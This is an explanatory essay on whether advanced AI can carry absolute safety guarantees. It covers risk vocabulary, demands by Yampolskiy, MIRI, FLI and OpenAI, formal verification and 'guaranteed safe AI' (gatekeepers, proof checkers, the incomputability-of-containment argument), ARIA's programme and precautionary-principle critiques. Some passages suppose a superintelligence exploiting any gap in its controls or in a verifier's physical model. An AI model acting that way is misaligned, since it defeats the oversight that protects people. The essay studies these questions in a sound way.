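# Absolute safety guarantees and acceptable-risk standards for advanced AI

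## What is a safety guarantee, and who asks for one?

Many people who build artificial intelligence believe that future systems could do enormous good but could also cause mass death or even human extinction. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and superintelligence, which means AI that is far better than people at essentially every cognitive task. Some people argue that nobody should build such systems until someone can guarantee that they are safe, or that they will benefit humanity. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors, food and medicines instead set a standard short of certainty and require the manufacturer to show that the product meets it.

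How far apart these approaches are depends on what a guarantee is, and people use the word for at least four different things.

### The vocabulary of risk

Risk is the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. A gas boiler in a rented flat, for example, might carry a one-in-ten chance of a cold shower and a one-in-a-million chance of a death from carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that a faulty boiler can give off. These are different risks, and the rarer one may be the one worth paying to prevent. To reduce the risk of death, the landlord fits a proper flue, pays for a yearly inspection and installs an alarm. The residual risk is what remains after these precautions, such as the chance that the flue cracks while the alarm's battery is dead. Spending more can reduce it, but not to zero while there is a boiler in the flat.

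Someone then has to decide whether to allow the activity despite the remaining risk. A risk is acceptable if the decision-maker allows the activity and asks for no further reduction. It is tolerable if the decision-maker allows the activity for its benefit (heat in January) on condition that somebody keeps the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, the landlord has to buy a second alarm, because it costs little and might save a life, but he does not have to replace the heating in the whole building if the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the gain. Writers on AI tend to say "acceptable" in both cases, which obscures the condition attached to a tolerable risk.

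The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and what happens if it is missing. Suppose the inspector never came and nobody knows whether the boiler's flue leaks. If the tenant carries the burden, the boiler stays on until she shows that the flue leaks. If the landlord carries it, the boiler stays off until he shows that it doesn't. The condition of the flue and the level of risk everyone would tolerate are the same in both cases. Only the default differs, and it matters more when less is known.

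### Four meanings of "guarantee"

The strongest promise an installer could make is that this boiler will never leak. That is certainty about the world, meaning that the probability of harm is exactly zero under all conditions.

A mathematician can offer a proof that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence, gave an example in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. Cryptographers called the system "provably secure". But nobody had proved that factoring is hard, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting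 a text of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was sound, but it did not cover that attack. Formal verification, which proves that software meets a written specification, has the same limit.

Engineers more often offer a probability bound with a stated confidence level. Say a factory tests 3,000 gas valves and none fails. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − 0.001)^3000, or about 5%. So the factory can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, assuming the tested valves resemble the ones in people's kitchens. Such a bound allows for failures, so some readers will not want to call it a guarantee. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* also distinguishes such bounds from guarantees. It gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA, where an estimate that the machine will produce a dangerous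 pathogen only 1% of the time is worth far less than an assurance that it never will.

Finally, a guarantee can be a conclusion that qualified experts accept, as when a gas engineer signs a safety certificate and a tenant moves in. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a formal version, in which technical teams must persuade a board with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) before passing each threshold on a list. Acceptance shows only what the experts believe, and they may be wrong, whether they rely on a proof, a bound, or only long experience. This kind of guarantee is attractive because a legislature can find out whether experts agree far more easily than whether they are right.

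### No catastrophe, or a benefit?

A promise that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe is different from a promise that it will benefit humanity. Stating the first promise precisely requires a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, such as a number of deaths, and a probability of crossing it. A system that nobody switches on keeps the first promise but provides no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes this point in *AGI Ruin* (2022) when he writes that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge.

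A promise of benefit needs three further things, and the first is an agreed measure. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes a definition by the researcher Worley, under which an AI is aligned with someone if it ranks any two choices in the same order as that person does. Worley noted that this is hard to extend to humanity, which may not have consistent preferences. Voting theory shows that a group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three futures A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are circular, so an AI that followed them would have no best future to aim for.

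Whether AGI counts as a benefit also depends on the baseline, which could be the world as it is today, the world as it would have become without AGI, or the world in which a more reckless developer built AGI first. These baselines give very different answers, and almost anything looks like a benefit compared with the last one.

The meaning of a guaranteed benefit also depends on who has to benefit. If nine people each gain 10 and a tenth loses 50, the total rises by 40, but one person is worse off. Taken strictly, a benefit to "all of humanity" requires that each of some eight billion people end up better off, and it is hard to think of a technology that has achieved this. If the phrase refers only to the total, it permits terrible losses for a minority, so a guarantee of benefit does not necessarily include a guarantee against catastrophe. It also matters whether people not yet born count.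 In the magazine Nautilus, Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy follow the philosopher Toby Ord in counting them, and so extend the period over which AI has to stay safe to every decade of the human future.

### Who asks for certainty or proof

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville comes closest to demanding certainty. He argues that people can at best hope for safer AI, never 100% safe AI, and that anything less than 100% is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. In the Nautilus article, he and Hunt call it unacceptable to have "only probabilistic confidence" that people can control such systems. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine. He said this "perpetual safety machine" would have to avoid every mistake, however much the AI improved itself and whoever tried to hack it.

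The word "perpetual" matters because small yearly risks accumulate. If a superintelligence carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and catastrophe would eventually become nearly certain. This is a reason to reject a constant yearly risk, but not to insist on zero risk, as Yampolskiy does. If the yearly risk started at 1 in 1,000 and halved each year, the total risk over all time would stay below 1 in 500.

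Yampolskiy believes perfect safety is impossible, so his standard amounts to a prohibition on superintelligence. But he judges safety research by how much it might improve the odds. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of his 2024 book, includes both the warning that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it and his remark that AI can become safer "in proportion to our efforts". Hunt takes a harder line in his Scientific American opinion article, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He rejects probabilistic solutions on the grounds that a superintelligence would exploit any hole, however small. He reports that Yampolskiy disagreed and thought research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt's own guess was an improvement from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.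 Jan Leike, then a head of safety research at OpenAI, told Hunt that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough".

A few researchers want proofs of safety. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a self-described manifesto, calls for designs that stay safe even against hostile AGIs and treats mathematical proof as humanity's most powerful tool. Dalrymple (2023), in a programme document for the British research agency ARIA, is more tentative, writing that scientific models of the world combined with proofs "may be the answer" to getting great benefit from AI without harm. The document uses the word "ensuring" to describe what the mathematics should do.

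MIRI's staff have warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone, but they have repeatedly disowned the idea of an absolute guarantee. In the 2013 article, MIRI gave two reasons why no AI can be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense. Nobody can be sure that the formal specification captures everything people care about, or that a long proof contains no error. Staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase. They still thought that a friendly AI needed a proof to have any chance of working, because of the compounding described above. An AI that rewrites its own code thousands of times has thousands of chances to go wrong. Yudkowsky had explained in 2005 that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, provided that the underlying logic is consistent, so the errors do not accumulate.

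MIRI's current position drops even that condition. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because the world may not match the model the proof relies on. Their example is the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. According to the circuit diagram, a program that writes only to memory cells 1 and 3 cannot alter cell 2 between them. In a physical chip, rapid changes to the two neighbours disturb cell 2 electromagnetically and flip its contents. They add that they approve of society taking justified risks, but disagree with AI developers about the size of the danger, which they compare to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with inadequate seatbelts.

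In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for "provable" alignment or "absolute certainty" that an AI won't kill everyone. If someone could build an AGI that carries out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, he writes, "I'll take it." No regulator would accept that risk, but he is comparing it with a world in which everyone dies by default, and in which other developers reach the same capability within a couple of years if the first one holds back. Those odds are an improvement on that baseline, so we can infer little from the remark about what risk he would tolerate if waiting were safe. It does show that someone can be among the fiercest opponents of building AGI today and still ask only for a probability bound that most people would find far too lax.

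### The public statements and OpenAI's mission

The best-known public demand came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which drew more than 31,000 signatures, argues that developers should build powerful AI only when there is good reason to be "confident that their effects will be positive" and that people can manage the risks. This standard covers benefit as well as safety. It requires more confidence as a system's possible effects grow, but it does not require certainty.

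Elsewhere, the letter's wording is stronger. Shared protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from the criminal courts. As legal precedent, a footnote cites a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The two standards differ, because a jury must be nearly certain to convict beyond reasonable doubt, while a product can injure people every year, as cars do, without posing an unreasonable risk. The letter gives no figure that would show which standard its drafters meant. The signatures are also weak evidence of a precise view, since the institute's own *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the text with a few outside experts and that the other signatories first saw it when asked to sign.

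In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter and stricter text. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its early signatories also included Steve Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The first condition is a guarantee in the sense of expert acceptance, but the statement leaves open how safe is safe enough and how many dissenters would break a "broad" consensus. One scientist could join the consensus at a risk of 1 in 100 and another only at 1 in a billion. The second condition, which pollsters can at least try to measure, concerns consent. The prohibition would stay if the public refused a superintelligence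 that every expert considered safe.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the most sweeping language of all. In the OpenAI Charter, it states a mission to "ensure" that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI (2015) was more modest in its launch announcement, where it aimed to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" and called the outcome uncertain. The Charter's wording is a stronger commitment, because even the way most likely to benefit humanity could have poor odds of doing so.

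*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces changes in the statement through the organisation's tax filings. OpenAI changed "most likely to benefit" to "benefits" in 2021, added "safely" in 2022, and in the filing for 2024 cut the statement to a sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. Gioino (2026) reported concern in Fortune that the company, now with profit-sharing investors on its board, would give safety less weight. The tax filings may make the change look more abrupt than it was, because the 2018 Charter already contained "ensure" and still lists long-term safety as a separate commitment.

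OpenAI's mission describes an aim to pursue while it builds AGI, and the company never made the benefit a condition of building it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company must "advance" its mission, which on its face is a duty of effort. Its chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission in *Our principles* but acknowledges that a future of widespread flourishing "is not guaranteed" and that no AI lab "can ensure a good future alone". He thereby withdraws any promise about the world that a reader might find in the mission's word "ensure".

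### Moving the burden of proof

Of all these people, only Yampolskiy and Hunt insist on certainty. More of them ask for a change in who has to supply the evidence. Hunt and Yampolskiy ask for this too, citing the precautionary principle (roughly, that protection should not wait for scientific certainty of harm). They argue that companies should have to show that their products are safe, rather than the public having to show that they are unsafe.

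The policy literature calls this "affirmative safety". *Taking control* (2023) proposes a ban on AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer presents evidence that the risk stays below an acceptable level. It criticises companies' own policies of testing for dangerous capabilities as they scale up, because these policies let development continue until a danger has appeared. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have a regulator set the thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would likewise have governments set the limits and developers show that they meet them, rather than looking for failures after the event. None of these proposals requires zero risk. They accept a tolerable level of risk, much like a nuclear regulator's, but refuse permission until the developer shows that the risk is within it.

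Legislators have used stronger language. *Safety Cases* (2024) cites a proposed California bill under which developers would supply a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". Any actual determination would rest on tests and argument, although "excludes" suggests certainty.

If the default answer is "no", developers need evidence of safety to proceed, and *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that a team that cannot make its safety case should stop at the checkpoint, even if the only reason is that nobody yet understands the systems well enough, and that a watertight case for very advanced models may be out of reach before training. While that remains true, neither a developer who must show a risk below one in a million nor one who must show no risk at all can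 proceed. The developer with the one-in-a-million limit can resume once somebody works out how to show that the risk is below the limit, whereas Yampolskiy's rule would never allow the other to resume.

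## Can a mathematical proof guarantee that an AI system is safe?

Testing alone cannot show that a system will never cause a catastrophe, because a test covers only the inputs someone tried. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Engineers already prove properties of ordinary software, and researchers who want provably safe AI hope to extend the method to AI systems.

### What a proof about software establishes

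Nearly every computer contains zlib, a file-compression library. A tester could compress and decompress a million files and check that each came back intact. Nora Ammann of the British research agency ARIA describes a stronger check, formal verification, in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. In 2026 a team that develops the proof language Lean used AI to rewrite zlib in Lean, and proved that decompress(compress(x)) = x for every possible file x.

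A theorem like this has the form "if assumptions A hold, the program has property S", and both A and S limit what it guarantees. Property S covers only the requirements somebody wrote down. A compression program that also sent a copy of each file to a stranger could satisfy the equation above, because the equation doesn't cover privacy. Assumptions A include everything the proof depends on but doesn't establish, such as that the processor works as its manual describes and that memory keeps what the program stored.

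The rowhammer attack on computer memory exploits a false assumption of this kind, that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. A proof that relied on this assumption could be valid at every step and still fail on a real chip. An engineer could add the disturbance from neighbouring cells to the model, and then prove that a program won't change a cell if it limits how often it writes to the cells on either side. But the engineer would know to add the disturbance only because somebody had already discovered it.

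### Why no checker works for every program

Some researchers think that theorems about what computers can compute already rule out such a guarantee. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such an algorithm, H, existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about it.

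In 1953 Henry Rice generalised the result to any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always determine whether program R, given data D, will harm people. For any program T with input I, we can build a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that is certain to harm someone. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops. Harm could therefore determine whether T stops for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm cannot exist. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence could run any program on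 data as complex as the state of the world, and concludes that containing it is "incomputable".

The result depends heavily on its definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to block the machine when it would harm people and allow it to act otherwise. Switching the machine off permanently prevents all the harm it could do, and fails this definition only because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem does not apply to a checker that can answer "not proved" if its operators treat that answer as a refusal. Such a checker would refuse HaltHarm, along with some harmless programs that nobody had managed to prove safe.

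Rice's theorem also leaves room for a proof about one particular program. It rules out any single method that works for all programs, including those designed to defeat it. Engineers who want a proof write the program and the proof together, and avoid any construction whose behaviour they cannot prove. The developers of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, did this in C, a language that can express any computation.

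A question that no general method can answer can still be answered in individual cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such problems are with about 40 idealised computers, each with only five working states, that nobody could prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration determined whether each machine of that size runs for ever, in a proof checked by computer.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated and rejected the suggestion that people could restrict AI to programs they can verify. They argued that a superintelligence worth having would take the state of the world as its input and work on problems such as epidemics and poverty, which are far beyond today's verification techniques. They may well be right, but this difficulty comes from having to describe the world, and it would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

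### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan for describing enough of the world to prove something useful. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The paper defines a "guaranteed safe" system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One of its examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

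The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. For the DNA screener, it would describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The paper grades world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 consists only of assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and level 2 is a learned model of causes that people can test against existing science. Level 3 is a model that human experts have audited in full, and level 4 is one proven to be a sound simplification of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Since nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, the paper suggests listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the AI against each of them.

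The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Specifications range from level 0 (none) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts). At level 1, a panel of people judges the system by intuition. At level 3, engineers write formal rules for limited properties, such as a drone staying inside a safe region, and at level 6 the rules cover safety comprehensively. For the screener, the specification would rule out any sequence whose risk of harmful use exceeds a set bound. That bound cannot be derived mathematically, and Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose it, ideally through collective deliberation.

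The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification. Its scale runs from no guarantee to a proven bound on the probability of failure:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Tests, improvised at level 1 and standardised at level 2 |
| 3–5 | Automated tests: randomised, then adapting to the AI's responses, then also using its internal states |
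| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 8 | A search that also shows, after a finite time, how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Even at level 9, a failure probability of zero means zero relative to the world model. By their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a perfect proof will actually stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a million seconds, which is less than twelve days. Keeping it at 99% for a year would require an ε of about 1 in 3 billion.

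The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a disaster. But it helps explain why the paper advises operators to watch for signs that the model is wrong, keep a trusted backup system ready, and consider verifying the AI for a limited period at a time.

Eight months earlier, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a much stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*, subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". The later paper, which both men also co-authored, recommends a portfolio of methods and allows that other routes to a guarantee may exist.

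The 2023 plan relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AGI would write software along with a proof that the software meets its specification, and a small, simple program would check the proof. Nobody would have to trust the AGI, because it cannot prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is. Chips would run only code that came with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed software would generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, which AI would then turn into ordinary code. In their example, terrorists try to use AGI to design and release a virus, but fail at every stage because the design software, DNA synthesisers and drones all require a proof of safety before they operate.

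### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, discusses the DNA example in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a machine that could prove a sequence safe for humans would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He adds that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules that formal verification depends on.

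Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, though this makes the guarantee correspondingly weaker. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people criticize those beliefs.

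The first and last of these replies are good answers to someone who wants a probability bound, but they concede the argument to anyone who, like Yampolskiy, wants certainty. The reply about dangerous plans is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while the verifier has to exclude every plan that could do harm. Listing possible human behaviours also creates a problem. If the model allows that a person might do anything after reading a chatbot's answer, then for almost every answer it will include someone who misuses it, and the verifier will refuse nearly all of them.

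In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel worries that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This seems a smaller problem. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate across a wide range of conditions, and that a specification can require the AI to stay within them. They admit that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

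A proof that an AI system is harmless would need a complete specification of harm, which nobody has. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on more details about the person who follows it than anyone could list, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the AI itself "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers can pick a measurable stand-in for harm, but a capable system may satisfy the stand-in and do harm anyway. If harm were measured by hospital admissions, for instance, a system could meet the specification by keeping sick people out of hospital.

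Proponents answer that other approaches to AI safety also need a statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help people write and criticise specifications. They also suggest starting with narrow specifications that don't need a theory of harm, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make anything on a list of known pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. These look achievable and useful, but a list of known pathogens gives no protection against a new one, which is what the terrorists in the 2023 example would ask the AGI to design.

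Verification may be intractable. A small modern AI model has a few billion numerical weights, which Hatfield-Dodds says is already far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but the conclusions would not apply to the actual model. Proponents can avoid verifying the network by checking only its outputs, or by having it write ordinary code and checking that. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI that writes verified code, but he doubts that explicit code can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, the unverified networks and their risks would remain.

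This objection is now much weaker for ordinary code. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, according to SoTA Letters, off-the-shelf AI models produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. The models didn't have to write the specifications themselves, so these results don't show that anyone can write a good specification for a complicated system.

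Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already compromised formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They propose a remedy from the 2023 paper, in which engineers would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, prove from physics that each one meets its specification, and combine them into larger systems. Devices would also erase their secret keys if they detect tampering. This could stop every attack included in the designers' physical model. But the proof that a device detects all tampering also relies on such a model, and an AGI more capable than the designers might find something they had left out.

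### What the research has produced

ARIA, which backs its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. As of April 2025, nine teams were to develop quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

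ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also abandoned a planned second round of projects in physical applications, because progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives little protection when anyone can get a similar model without one. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

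The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, including systems that contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further cut-off for proposals on 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. In every eight-week cycle, an independent red team will test what the others build by attacking it. Earlier projects have produced groundwork, such as mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains based on interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA has not announced a frontier model that works behind a gatekeeper.

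The programme runs until the end of 2027 and may well make proofs about software much easier to produce. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A proof of the firewall's security would hold against both human and AI attackers, as long as its assumptions were true. It would not cover the AI models that help write the code, and Ammann still considers it an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

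## Does it make sense to demand zero risk when every choice carries some?

Even a flawless safety proof leaves some risk, because the model of the world it relies on may be inaccurate. Anyone who insists on zero risk must therefore reject every advanced AI system. Critics reply that the same standard also rules out not building one, since that carries risk too, so it cannot help anyone choose between the two.

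### A rule that forbids every option

The philosopher Martin Peterson has given the zero-risk demand a precise form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports. Decide how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. Then, if an option has any chance above zero of an outcome that bad, remove it from the list. Applied to superintelligence, the rule runs into trouble quickly:

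1. Building superintelligence has some chance of ending in catastrophe, so the rule removes that option.
2. Not building it also has some chance of ending in catastrophe. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could kill most people in a world without superintelligence, and a superintelligence might have prevented it.
3. So the rule removes that option too.
4. People will either build superintelligence or not, and the rule has nothing to say about which.

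Even if the rule counted only the catastrophes that an option causes, it would forbid almost every policy, because almost every policy has some chance of causing one. A company that declines to build an AI does not cause a pandemic. But a government that bans AI has to enforce the ban, and there is some chance that enforcing it against a rival power would start a war.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this charge famous. *Laws of Fear* (2005) calls the precautionary principle incoherent and potentially paralysing, because there are risks on all sides. His earlier paper, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), gives examples in which it is unclear which policy is the precautionary one. A country that rejects nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A regulator who requires long trials before a medicine goes on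 sale protects some patients from a bad drug but keeps a good one from other patients.

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle as truisms. One example is the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective environmental protection. He objects to stronger versions, closer to what the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002, that society should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Hunt and Yampolskiy ask for much the same standard for AI.

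Neil Manson made a related objection in 2002, which Turner and Hartzell summarise in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). According to Manson, every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether the activity would cause it, and a remedy. What he called the "catastrophe principle" requires a remedy whenever, for all anyone knows, the activity might cause a catastrophe. Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the mere possibility of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. The classic reply is that, for all anyone knows, there is a God who punishes people for believing on those grounds. Similarly, for all anyone knows, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe in the long run.

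### Two options under three rules

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a superintelligence to be built, and its advisers know the chance of a catastrophe in the next fifty years under each choice. Nobody has such figures, so the ones below are invented, only to show how three rules differ. The zero-risk rule excludes any option with any chance of catastrophe. The least-risk rule picks the option with the smaller chance. The veto forbids building a superintelligence unless somebody shows that doing so carries no risk.

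| Invented chance of catastrophe | Zero risk | Least risk | Veto with a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 5%, don't build 1% | Nothing left | Don't build | Don't build |
| Build 1%, don't build 3% | Nothing left | Build | Don't build |

The zero-risk rule fails in both rows, and it would still fail if the chances were 90% and one in a billion. The least-risk rule gives an answer unless there is a tie, but it requires the figures, or at least a judgement about which is larger, and it leaves out every benefit except avoiding catastrophe. The veto requires no figures, but it gives the same answer in both rows, and in the lower row that answer triples the chance of catastrophe.

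### Peterson's theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a broader claim, that nobody can reasonably apply any version of the principle to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. His argument is a proof that precaution conflicts with other principles of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of the main theorem, which cannot all be true:

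- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Archimedes.** If a mediocre outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, nobody should prefer the other.
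- **Total order.** People can compare any two acts, and their preferences never run in a circle.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedes premise with a gamble that has four equally likely results: +10, +5, −5 and −10. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and then shifting ten points from −10 to −5 makes it exactly as good as it was at the start. The Archimedes premise therefore implies that the original and altered gambles are equally good. But if −10 stands for a fatal outcome, the precaution premise implies that the altered gamble is better, because the chance of that outcome falls from 25% to 15%.

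Someone who believes in precaution should probably reject the Archimedes premise, as Boyer-Kassem does. He notes that Peterson introduced it specially for the theorem, and argues that the point of singling out fatal outcomes is that ordinary gains cannot compensate for them. He also points out that the precaution premise compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. If one design could kill everyone in a single way with a 3% chance, and another in five separate ways with a 2% chance each, the premise would favour the second design, although its total risk is about 10%. Sometimes nobody can list the outcomes at all, as when manufacturers began using the chemicals that turned out to destroy the ozone layer.

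Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, repairs much of the theorem. His version covers acts with only one catastrophic outcome. It does not require dominance or a total order, and it does not assume that people can compare every pair of options or assign a probability to every event. Instead of the Archimedes premise, he needs only one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes, where the act that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. If such a pair exists, the precaution premise is false.

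This theorem is stronger, but it also makes the choice clearer. Someone who believes in precaution can keep the principle by holding that no gain justifies a substantially greater chance of catastrophe. Many people will find that too strict, since governments allow research on dangerous viruses to develop vaccines, but it isn't a contradiction. Even given the theorem, the precaution premise still offers guidance, because it favours the less dangerous act. This premise, which the theorem targets, is milder in one respect than Yampolskiy's zero-risk standard, because it ignores negligible chances of catastrophe.

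### Repairs to the principle

Philosophers have tried to keep the idea of precaution without letting it prevent every action. Peterson himself had earlier helped defend the principle against the charge of absolutism in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, written with Sandin and other colleagues.

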